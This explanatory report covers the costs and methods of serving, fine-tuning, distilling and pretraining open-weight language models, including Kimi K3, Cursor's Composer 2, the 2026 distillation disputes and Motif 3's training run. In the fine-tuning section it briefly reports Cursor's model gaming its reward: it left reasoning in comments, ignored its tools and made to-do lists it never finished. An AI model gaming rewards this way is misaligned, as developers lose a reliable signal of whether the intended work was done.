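Published speeds are a poor guide to what a busy operator will get. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, the other main serving program, reports 118 tokens a second for a single user, and 370 with a small "draft" model that guesses several tokens ahead for K3 to check. When Umans tried a similar draft model on busy machines, throughput on SGLang fell by 27%. The two results are compatible because checking wrong guesses does little harm when chips are idle, but under heavy load it takes capacity from other users.

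### Testing, monitoring and staff

Faulty serving software can make a good model give bad answers, or stop it from running at all. The H200 user first tried vLLM, which loaded about 130 gigabytes of weights onto each chip whether the job used sixteen chips or thirty-two. A bug had apparently copied part of the model to every chip instead of dividing it among them. SGLang worked only after two fixes to the network and file settings.

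Before opening its service, Umans ran 44 tests of whether the model called outside tools correctly. One setup passed them all, but the one Umans put into production passed 42, and both failures involved the same optional argument. The operator of a live service has to watch waiting times, speed per user, memory use and errors, and should repeat a fixed set of test questions after every software update. An operator that serves the public also has to look for abuse, because no outside provider does.

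Getting started takes few people. The H200 report appears to be one person's work, done by about the day after the release. Umans had K3 online on release day and generally available within a week, but it already ran other large models. Keeping a service running takes more people. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes more than four people, even before allowing for holidays and illness. As a rough guess, two or three good engineers could run K3 for a single organisation during office hours, and a reliable public service would need six to ten.

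### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning usually starts with a few thousand to a few million example prompts, each paired with the answer the operator wants. For each prompt, the training program compares the model's predictions with that answer token by token and adjusts the weights slightly to make the answer more likely. The operator keeps some examples out of training and stops when the model no longer improves on them.

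Full fine-tuning can change every weight. It needs much more memory than running the model because, for each weight, the program typically keeps a working copy (2 bytes), a more precise copy (4 bytes), the direction in which to change it (2 bytes) and two running averages that steady the changes (8 bytes together). At 16 bytes per weight, K3 would need about 45 terabytes, or about twenty B300 machines, which is roughly the size of the cluster on which Harvey made Tenet.

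The computation is cheap by comparison. Training K3's 104 billion active parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, by the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, that is around 430 chip-hours, or less than $1,000 at Hyperstack's price. Real jobs run less efficiently, and most of the money goes on good examples and repeated attempts. Harvey's two months on 150 chips come to about 216,000 chip-hours, which would have cost about $430,000 at $2 an hour, and B300s rent for more than that.

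Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced a way around the memory problem in 2021, low-rank adaptation, usually called LoRA. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is 4,096 × 4,096, which makes 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they have 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many. B starts out as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. The frozen weights need no running averages or higher-precision copies, so an operator that can run a model can often train an adapter for it with little more hardware. The adapter is also a small file, so a host can keep one copy of the model in memory and switch adapters for different customers.

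An adapter of rank 16 can change each matrix in only sixteen independent directions, which limits what it can learn. Dan Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that low-rank adapters learned less programming and mathematics than full fine-tuning did, but damaged the model's other skills less. The disadvantage seems smaller in reinforcement learning, where Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that adapters matched full fine-tuning, probably because a reward carries much less information than a worked example.

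### Reinforcement learning on tasks

Training on examples teaches a model to imitate them. For long tasks such as repairing software, an operator may have no ideal answer for the model to imitate, but it can check whether an attempt worked and use the result for reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of doing this with a model another company trained. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, tested several base models and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones. Cursor first continued the pretraining, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

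For each task, the model made several attempts. Each attempt ran in its own virtual computer with the tools a real Cursor user would have. Cursor scored the results for correctness, brevity and good engineering, and compared each score with the group's average:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task, so tasks can't be too easy or too hard.

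Many developers also divide the advantage by the standard deviation (the spread) of the group's rewards, which can exaggerate small differences. Suppose three attempts earn 1 and the fourth fails and earns 0. After the division, the failed attempt has an advantage of −1.73. If the fourth attempt instead succeeds but earns 0.99 because of a clumsy comment, its advantage is still −1.73, so training would penalize the comment as harshly as the failure. Cursor left out the division for this reason.

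The training infrastructure was harder to get right than the formula. Cursor ran hundreds of thousands of virtual computers in each cluster and spread its training chips over three regions. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the model during its attempts at tasks. Rounding differences between Fireworks' software and Cursor's could send the same token to different experts, so Cursor recorded which experts were chosen during each attempt and made the training program use the same ones. In one of Cursor's number formats, fast approximate division made training collapse after about a hundred steps.

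Other operators no longer have to write all of this themselves. LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, released a tool called Miles that could run reinforcement learning on K3 from the day its weights came out. Operators still need tasks and reliable ways to score them, which the download doesn't include.

### How fine-tuning goes wrong

Fine-tuning a model heavily on one subject can make it worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. The operator can detect this by running a broad set of tests before and after training. Tests of the new skill alone won't show that a legal model, say, has become worse at arithmetic or at refusing dangerous requests. Common remedies are to mix general examples into the training data, train for less time or use an adapter.

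Models also learn to earn reward without doing what their developers wanted. Cursor's model started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used only the command line and ignored its other tools. Cursor added rewards and penalties to correct such habits, including a penalty for making to-do lists and leaving the items unfinished. The usual sign of this failure is that the reward keeps rising while people who read the output like it less, so the failure goes unnoticed if nobody reads the output.

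Overfitting to a test is harder for outsiders to spot. Public tests leak into training data, and Cursor's researchers note that OpenAI stopped reporting one popular coding test after finding that leading models could reproduce its answers from memory. Cursor built a private test, CursorBench, from its own engineers' work. This avoids leaks, but it also means that the test closely resembles the work Cursor trained the model to do. Cursor's results show the difference this makes, in per cent of tasks solved:

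| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2 gained 25 points on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, but less than one point on SWE-bench Multilingual when compared with Moonshot's figure for the base model. The base model could apparently already do most of the SWE-bench tasks in a setup that suited it. Some of the CursorBench gain therefore probably comes from learning Cursor's tools and habits. That is valuable to Cursor's customers, but it is weak evidence that the model has become better at programming in general. Terminal-Bench gives better evidence of a broader improvement.

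### What fine-tuning can add

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how good a model can become after post-training, given the compute used to pretrain it. The study uses test results for about 5,000 existing models and new evaluations of about 2,000 more, from 2022 to 2026. For each of six tests, it estimates a ceiling, the score that only about 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given level of pretraining compute. The ceiling rises with compute and then levels off, and an S-shaped curve fits this pattern well.

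The estimated ceilings for a base model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP (roughly a third of what DeepSeek used to pretrain the base of R1) were 56% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge; 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics test; and 83% on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions exactly. The base models themselves already scored close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but well below the ceilings on mathematics and instruction-following.

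So post-training can greatly help a model use what it already knows, but it adds little broad knowledge. An operator that wants a model to reason through a contract, follow a house style or work with a set of tools has a good chance of success. One that wants a model to know much more about the world should look for a better base model. The ceilings on four of the six tests, including MMLU-Pro, also barely changed from one generation of models to the next. The mathematics ceiling kept rising as developers found better ways to train models with the same amount of pretraining compute. An operator can therefore apply a new training method to old weights and get a model that reasons better, but probably not one that knows much more.

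These patterns come from observing models that other people built, not from experiments, and Zhang and colleagues accept that a new kind of training could raise the ceilings. The finding also doesn't rule out teaching a model a narrow body of facts. For example, Cursor's extra pretraining steadily improved Kimi K2.5's predictions of Cursor's own code. In a trial on a smaller model, versions that predicted code better also received more reward during later reinforcement learning.

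Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds skills or only makes a model more consistent. One test is to let the model try each task several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only made the model give its best answer more often, its average score would rise but this best-of-several score would not. Several studies have found roughly that pattern. At Cursor, both scores rose, which suggests the model began to solve tasks it had previously failed on every try. This is one company's result on one kind of work, where success is unusually easy to check.

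### Cursor and Harvey

Soon after Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, outsiders reported that it was a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In a public statement reproduced by Willison, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor therefore depended on Moonshot for the base model and on Fireworks to run it during training.

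Cursor used the same Moonshot base again in May for Composer 2.5, which came third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's post-training at 85% of the total compute. If that total includes Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot but still started from Moonshot's weights.

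Cursor ended its reliance on a base model someone else had trained by joining a company that could pretrain its own. In June, SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, said it would buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock. *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that the two were already training a model of more than 1.5 trillion parameters from scratch, on over 100,000 chips. In July, SpaceX released Grok 4.5, the first model its AI division trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by the end of November, SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build but kept what had made it popular, the software around the model. Cursor contributed customers, realistic tasks and a skilled reinforcement-learning team, while SpaceX contributed chips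 and people who had pretrained models before.

Harvey has no such owner. It can keep improving Tenet indefinitely, and nobody can take away its copy of K3. If it wants a better base model, it has to wait for Moonshot or another developer to publish one and accept its licence. It then has to repeat much of its training and testing, because adapters and changed weights made for one model don't fit another.

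## Training on a stronger model's outputs

Good examples are the expensive part of fine-tuning, and a strong model can write them much faster than people can. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student gains some of the skills that the teacher's developer paid to build. For an organisation that can already fine-tune, distillation looks like a shortcut from operating models to building them. In 2026 it became a subject of dispute between the United States and China.

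### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

"Distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a method in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 7%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Training brings the student's probabilities, q, closer to the teacher's, p, by reducing this quantity:

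loss at one position = −Σ p(v) × log q(v), summed over every token v

A developer who has only the teacher's text sees one token at each position, so the formula shrinks to the one used in ordinary fine-tuning:

loss at one position = −log q(the token the teacher wrote)

The text shows that the teacher wrote "Canberra" but not how much probability it gave to "Sydney", so the student needs more examples to learn the same thing.

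Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the 2015 method doesn't work through an API, because providers don't reveal the probabilities it needs. Most of what people now call distillation is therefore training on generated text. Someone with an open-weight teacher can compute the probabilities and use either method.

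### From prompts to a finished model

The developer first collects prompts. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that a typical collection has around a million and that getting them is often the hardest part. The developer then sends the prompts to the stronger model and saves its answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. Leading providers usually hide that reasoning, and Lambert thinks the answers would be very hard to train on without it.

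Next, the developer filters the answers. A program can check mathematics and code, and another model can score the rest. A narrow project may need only a small set. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, one of which describes such a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two languages for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

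The student then trains on the surviving examples. A developer can stop there, but the best models also go through a lot of reinforcement learning. A teacher can help grade the student's attempts at tasks, but the student has to generate those attempts itself. According to Lambert, generating them takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, so a distilling developer still needs plenty of chips.

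### What DeepSeek-R1 passed on

DeepSeek carried out one of the best-documented distillations, with its own R1 as the teacher. It used about 800,000 samples, some 600,000 of them reasoning problems, to train Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts. Epoch AI compared R1 with its Qwen2.5 students on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students; MATH, a broader set of mathematics problems; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions:

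| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matches its teacher on MATH but trails it by 22 points on GPQA. The smallest student's GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Someone who judged distillation by MATH alone would conclude that model size hardly matters.

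Passing on the skills took little compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours, while the rest of the work on R1 and its precursor R1-Zero took 142,000, not counting the base model. Epoch AI estimates that the data contains about 4 billion tokens. One pass through it with a 32-billion-parameter student takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations by C ≈ 6 × N × D, or about 530 chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier for fine-tuning. These figures leave out Alibaba's pretraining of the Qwen models. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a small model, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that distillation worked better.

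The Qwen students also gained less broadly than their mathematics scores suggest. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, tested the 32-billion student alongside the version of Qwen2.5 32B that Alibaba had post-trained itself. The two share the same pretraining, so the differences come from what happened afterwards:

| Test | Alibaba's own version | R1's student |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7 | 70.3 |
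| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 44.6 | 61.8 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| AlpacaEval (general chat) | 81.9 | 26.2 |

Unlike the student, R1 itself was good at chat. The order of training probably explains much of the difference. After fine-tuning R1 on the same kind of data, DeepSeek gave it another round of reinforcement learning, which raised its AlpacaEval score from 62.1 to 87.6 in DeepSeek's tests, whereas the students learned only from the text and had no reinforcement learning.

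### How much computing distillation saves

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, offers a broader test. Its developers trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model partly on examples written by other models, using about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen 3 32B. Olmo 3 scores higher than Qwen 3 on the 2025 AIME (78.1 to 70.9) but lower on GPQA (57.5 to 67.3) and LiveCodeBench (83.3 to 90.2). Epoch AI says Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size, but its developers, Ettinger and colleagues, claim only to have narrowed the gap with those models.

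Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed, since the project improved other parts of training too. The saving also excludes the computing used to write the examples. Lambert recalls that the team used millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer, plus cloud credits, to generate synthetic data. The training run took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, or roughly 1.4 million chip-hours. The supercomputer used a different type of chip, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but writing the examples clearly took a lot of computing. A developer that uses another company's API gets that computing for the price of the tokens, which is a large part of the appeal for developers short of chips.

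Epoch AI concluded in April 2026, from these cases and OpenAI's small "mini" models, that distillation could let a developer get close to broad frontier capabilities with several times less compute. It doubted that the saving would make up for the tenfold gap between leaders and followers, and called its evidence patchy. One reason for doubt is that small models learn less, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of skills. Another is that the largest gains are narrow. The R1 students needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score, but orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score.

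The leaders can also keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to chosen customers. Even a model that anyone can buy may come out too late to help train a rival's next model. Lambert thinks the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5 probably had no effect on the training of Kimi K3 or Z.AI's GLM-5.2, because those models were too far along when Fable 5 came out.

### The accusations of 2026

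American suspicions of Chinese developers predate R1. In 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI and Anthropic both have terms that restrict the use of their outputs to develop competing models.

The most detailed accusation by a company is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had also used resellers to get access. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The main targets were Claude's reasoning, coding and use of software tools. Anthropic said that when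 it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is common and legitimate, and that leading companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objected to the false accounts and to rivals acquiring its models' capabilities cheaply. Anthropic competes with the three companies. It also supports American limits on chip exports to China, and presented the findings as further grounds for them.

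On 8 September, in a joint advisory, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added Alibaba, Z.AI and StepFun, another Chinese developer, to the three companies that Anthropic had named. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused the six of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, as quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They added that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained this way. They also said the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is not a claim that Beijing directed them.

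China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day as groundless. In Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US. The article adds that the agencies provided no evidence and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that at private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had also called distillation a standard method and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but had made no concrete commitments.

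### How much it helped the Chinese developers

Much of the argument about false accounts and broken terms could be true even if distillation had contributed little to Chinese models. Reuters's sources disagreed about how much it had contributed. The US official said Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had closed in on American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

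Lambert estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, totaled between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. That was enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of such examples. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek's total was 1.5 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, which Lambert expected to have a negligible effect on its next model. A similar amount, 4 billion tokens, made Qwen models good at competition mathematics, but DeepSeek had much less to gain because it already had strong reasoning models.

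Token counts are a crude guide to how much a teacher's outputs helped a student, because a badly matched teacher can make the student worse. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that the Olmo team struggled to update its recipe to use stronger teachers. Training the same model twice, with and without the American outputs, would be a better test, but only the developers could do that.

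The analyst Ben Thompson argued that distillation would become more important because developers were using stronger models during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's report partly supports this, since it describes DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers. Lambert replied that there were very few samples, that such grading is messy, and that using the strongest models at scale would cost too much. He thinks distillation matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. But he still expects distillation to help a developer entering a new field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

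### If the stronger model disappeared

A developer that distils has its own building capacity only if it could keep improving without the teacher model. R1-Zero is the best public evidence that DeepSeek, one of the accused companies, could. To train it, DeepSeek took a base model it had pretrained, gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct results in the right format, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in about 198 hours on 512 chips.

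DeepSeek had some outside help with that result. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used in pretraining contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add any deliberately. The American agencies also say DeepSeek's organised campaigns began in late 2024, shortly before R1 was released. But some text from another model in the pretraining data can't account for a fivefold improvement during reinforcement learning.

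Opinions differ on what a complete cut-off would do. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that frontier outputs are very useful for getting a model started on reasoning, but that losing them would not hold Chinese developers back very much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would be worse for independent developers than for large technology companies, which have valuable data of their own.

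The outlook is less encouraging for groups that only fine-tune. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Without new models to learn from, such a group could keep training on the outputs of open-weight models it had already downloaded, but would gain less each time. Moonshot or Z.AI, which have their own base models and reinforcement learning, would more likely be delayed, especially in fields where they had not yet built their own tasks and checks.

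## Training a model from scratch

A developer that starts from random weights has to make the choices that a fine-tuner inherits, such as which text to train on, how to design the network and how large to make it. Most of the procedure is public, so learning it is easier than noticing, partway through an expensive run, that one of those choices was wrong.

Two runs from 2026 are unusually well documented. Motif Technologies, a Korean start-up with fewer than 30 staff, released the weights of Motif 3 in July and described its methods in a technical report, *Motif 3* (2026). The model has 314 billion parameters, 13.2 billion of them active. Kan and colleagues put the computing cost at about $15 million, including experiments. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University in 2024, is training a larger model in public, with live logs. That model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion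 of them active, and trains on 18 trillion tokens, according to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), a post by Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's full-time engineers.

Motif 3 trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × N × D gives:

Motif 3: 6 × (13.2 × 10⁹) × (12.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP

Marin: 6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

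Magic, an American start-up that trains coding models, uses the same formula in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) and gets 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the leading open-weight models. Motif's run was about a tenth of that size.

### Gathering and filtering text

Most pretraining text starts out as web pages, usually from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The developer extracts the readable text, removes duplicates and filters what is left with a small model trained to recognise useful writing. In 2024, for example, the DataComp-LM project started with about 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and kept less than 4 trillion. The developer then adds code, research papers and mathematics, removes questions that appear in common tests, and decides how much of each kind of text to use.

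Motif avoided much of this work by taking about 70% of its training text from Nemotron, a collection of datasets published by Nvidia, though it filtered parts of it further. Motif collected and processed most of the rest itself, adding Korean, legal and financial text. Training began with mostly general text from 19 datasets and later drew on 57, with a growing share of mathematics, code and science.

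Motif trained its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. This tokenizer can treat a common phrase such as "of the" as a single token, so an English token covers 5.68 bytes on average, compared with 4.70 for the tokenizer OpenAI used for GPT-4o. Motif estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion in any of the other tokenizers it compared. Token counts from different developers are therefore only roughly comparable.

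Better data may have contributed more to recent progress than better network designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, while newer designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of Motif's, and the tests were easy, so the ratio may differ for large models. If it is even roughly right, a newcomer that downloads Nvidia's data gets a large part of six years' progress for free.

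Bad data can go unnoticed for a long time because the model may learn to predict it well. A team that doesn't check its training data for test questions can publish inflated scores without knowing it. In 2025, while finishing a 32-billion-parameter model, Marin's developers discovered that a mathematics dataset contained test questions and that their shuffling method mixed documents poorly. They corrected both problems and repeated the final stage of training.

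### Choosing a design and testing it on small models

Motif took most of its design from published work. A central part of any language model is attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. DeepSeek had published a way to compress the stored results of attention. Motif combined it with a method that computes two patterns of attention and subtracts one from the other, which cancels some of the attention paid to irrelevant text. In trials on models of about 10 billion parameters, the combination reached a given loss with 9.2% fewer tokens than DeepSeek's method alone. (Loss, as in the earlier formulas, measures how badly the model predicts the next token.)

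Such trials are useful because loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version of this scaling law in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A developer finds the other four numbers by training a set of small models and fitting the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With those values, the formula predicts:

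| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.91 |

Each row takes a hundred times as much compute as the one above, and each step brings roughly half the improvement of the last. The table uses 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found best for a fixed compute budget. Motif used nearly 950 tokens per active parameter. The comparison is inexact for a mixture of experts, but the reason for the extra training is fairly clear. The developer pays for it once, whereas more active parameters make every answer more expensive.

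A fitted curve applies only to the recipe that produced it, so a developer that changes the data or the design has to fit a new curve. Magic tested proposed changes on models of three sizes because it had found that many improvements to tiny models disappeared in bigger ones. It also found that removing some features that most language models have did no harm at scale.

Before the large run was far along, Marin's developers publicly predicted the finished model's loss on Paloma, a standard set of texts, using runs 300 times smaller. If that means 300 times less compute, each small run took about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier for fine-tuning, that is about 5,800 chip-hours, or $12,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Such a forecast is useful during the run because a team that knows what the loss should be at each stage can see early that something is wrong.

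Open Athena said pretraining would finish on 1 December 2026. It called the predicted score a lower bound on performance because Marin planned to improve the model during the run. A worse score would therefore mean that something had failed to scale, but a better one wouldn't confirm the original forecast, since the improvements could have produced it.

### Bringing up the cluster

Motif had 768 Nvidia B200 chips, enough to fill 96 machines with eight chips each. During training, every chip has to finish its share of a batch of text before the weights change and the next batch begins, so one slow chip or faulty cable can delay the rest. Before a long run, engineers test machines individually and then in larger groups, measure how well the network between them performs, and practise restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything needed to continue the run.

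The engineers must also decide how to divide the model among the chips. The model's experts exchange a lot of data, so Motif kept that traffic inside each machine, where connections are fastest, and spread the rest of the model over groups of eight machines. On 768 chips, this layout gives twelve copies of the model. Each copy processes different text, and then the copies combine their updates.

Standard software did not fully meet Motif's needs. The default program for spreading a model over many chips allowed only one exchange of results at a time, which repeatedly stalled the computation, so Motif's engineers changed it to allow several. Long documents also caused delays. In one sequence, a single chip had 3.5 times the average attention work, even though every chip held the same number of tokens. Motif divided such sequences differently and estimated the work in each one beforehand to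 distribute them more evenly.

Inefficient software wastes money, but a mistake in the software can ruin the model. In 2025 Hugging Face trained a 3-billion-parameter model called SmolLM3. After about a trillion tokens, its developers noticed that it was scoring worse than a smaller model they had made earlier. They found that the software had given the same random starting numbers to chips holding different pieces of the same layer, when each chip should have had different ones. The loss curve had looked normal, so without the earlier model for comparison, the team might have continued for much longer before noticing the problem. They fixed the error and restarted training from the beginning.

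### During the run

Hardware failures are frequent but mostly routine. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, an early open model trained on 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. By 2024, when Meta described training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, software handled nearly all of this recovery work automatically. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and still spent over 90% of the time training.

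Llama 3's training was interrupted about once every 51,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of Motif's size would stop about every 66 hours, and one with 100,000 chips about every half hour. A small team can therefore manage by restarting jobs by hand, but this is not feasible for the largest clusters.

A chip that miscalculates without reporting an error is more dangerous than one that stops. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to such silent faults, but that count excludes any that went unnoticed. The first sign may be a jump in the loss with no cause in the data. Engineers who suspect a fault can repeat the same step on different chips and compare the results.

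Loss normally falls smoothly, apart from small fluctuations. A sudden rise, called a loss spike, may pass by itself or destroy the model. OPT-175B's developers repeatedly went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Marin's developers had spikes throughout much of their 32-billion-parameter run in 2025. After milder remedies failed, they changed the attention design and continued training from the existing weights. Teams have no formula for choosing a remedy. Going back to a checkpoint too early wastes days of computing, though less than going back too late.

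Mixtures of experts can also fail because of uneven routing. If the routing component happens to send more tokens to a few experts early on, those experts get more training, improve and receive still more tokens, while others learn almost nothing. The developer then stores 384 experts but gets the benefit of far fewer. Motif added random noise to the early routing choices so that more experts would be used, and put extra pressure on the earliest layers to spread their tokens evenly. When those layers still occasionally collapsed, Motif overwrote the collapsed layer's routing weights with those of a neighbouring layer that had not collapsed. The problem did not return after these replacements.

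An even spread of tokens does not prove that the experts are healthy, so Motif tracked several measurements in each layer. The *Motif 3* report gives its rules of thumb:

| Measurement | Healthy | Warning | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sent to the least-used expert, relative to the median | above 0.7 | below 0.3 | An expert gets too little training |
| Smallest expert's output weights, relative to the median | above 0.8 | below 0.5 | An expert receives tokens but contributes little |
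| Greatest similarity between two experts' outputs | below 0.5 | above 0.8 | Experts have learned the same thing |
| Largest output value, relative to the typical size | – | above about 10 | Numerical instability may follow |

Anyone can now copy these thresholds, though they come from one design and may need adjusting for another. A newcomer without them could train a model with dozens of dead experts for weeks and see only a loss slightly worse than expected.

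Motif also had to modify published methods. Moonshot's method for keeping attention scores from growing too large shrinks two sets of weights, called queries and keys, by equal amounts. In Motif 3 several queries share each key, and in preliminary experiments equal shrinking drove the key weights towards zero, so Motif applied most of the shrinking to the queries. Another borrowed design, which carries information between layers in several parallel streams, caused trouble at the full model's size and depth because it could amplify signals slightly in layer after layer until some values became extremely large. Motif gradually reduced the maximum amplification during the run. It also penalised extreme values directly, which removed the isolated ones, but the growth then spread across many more parts of the network.

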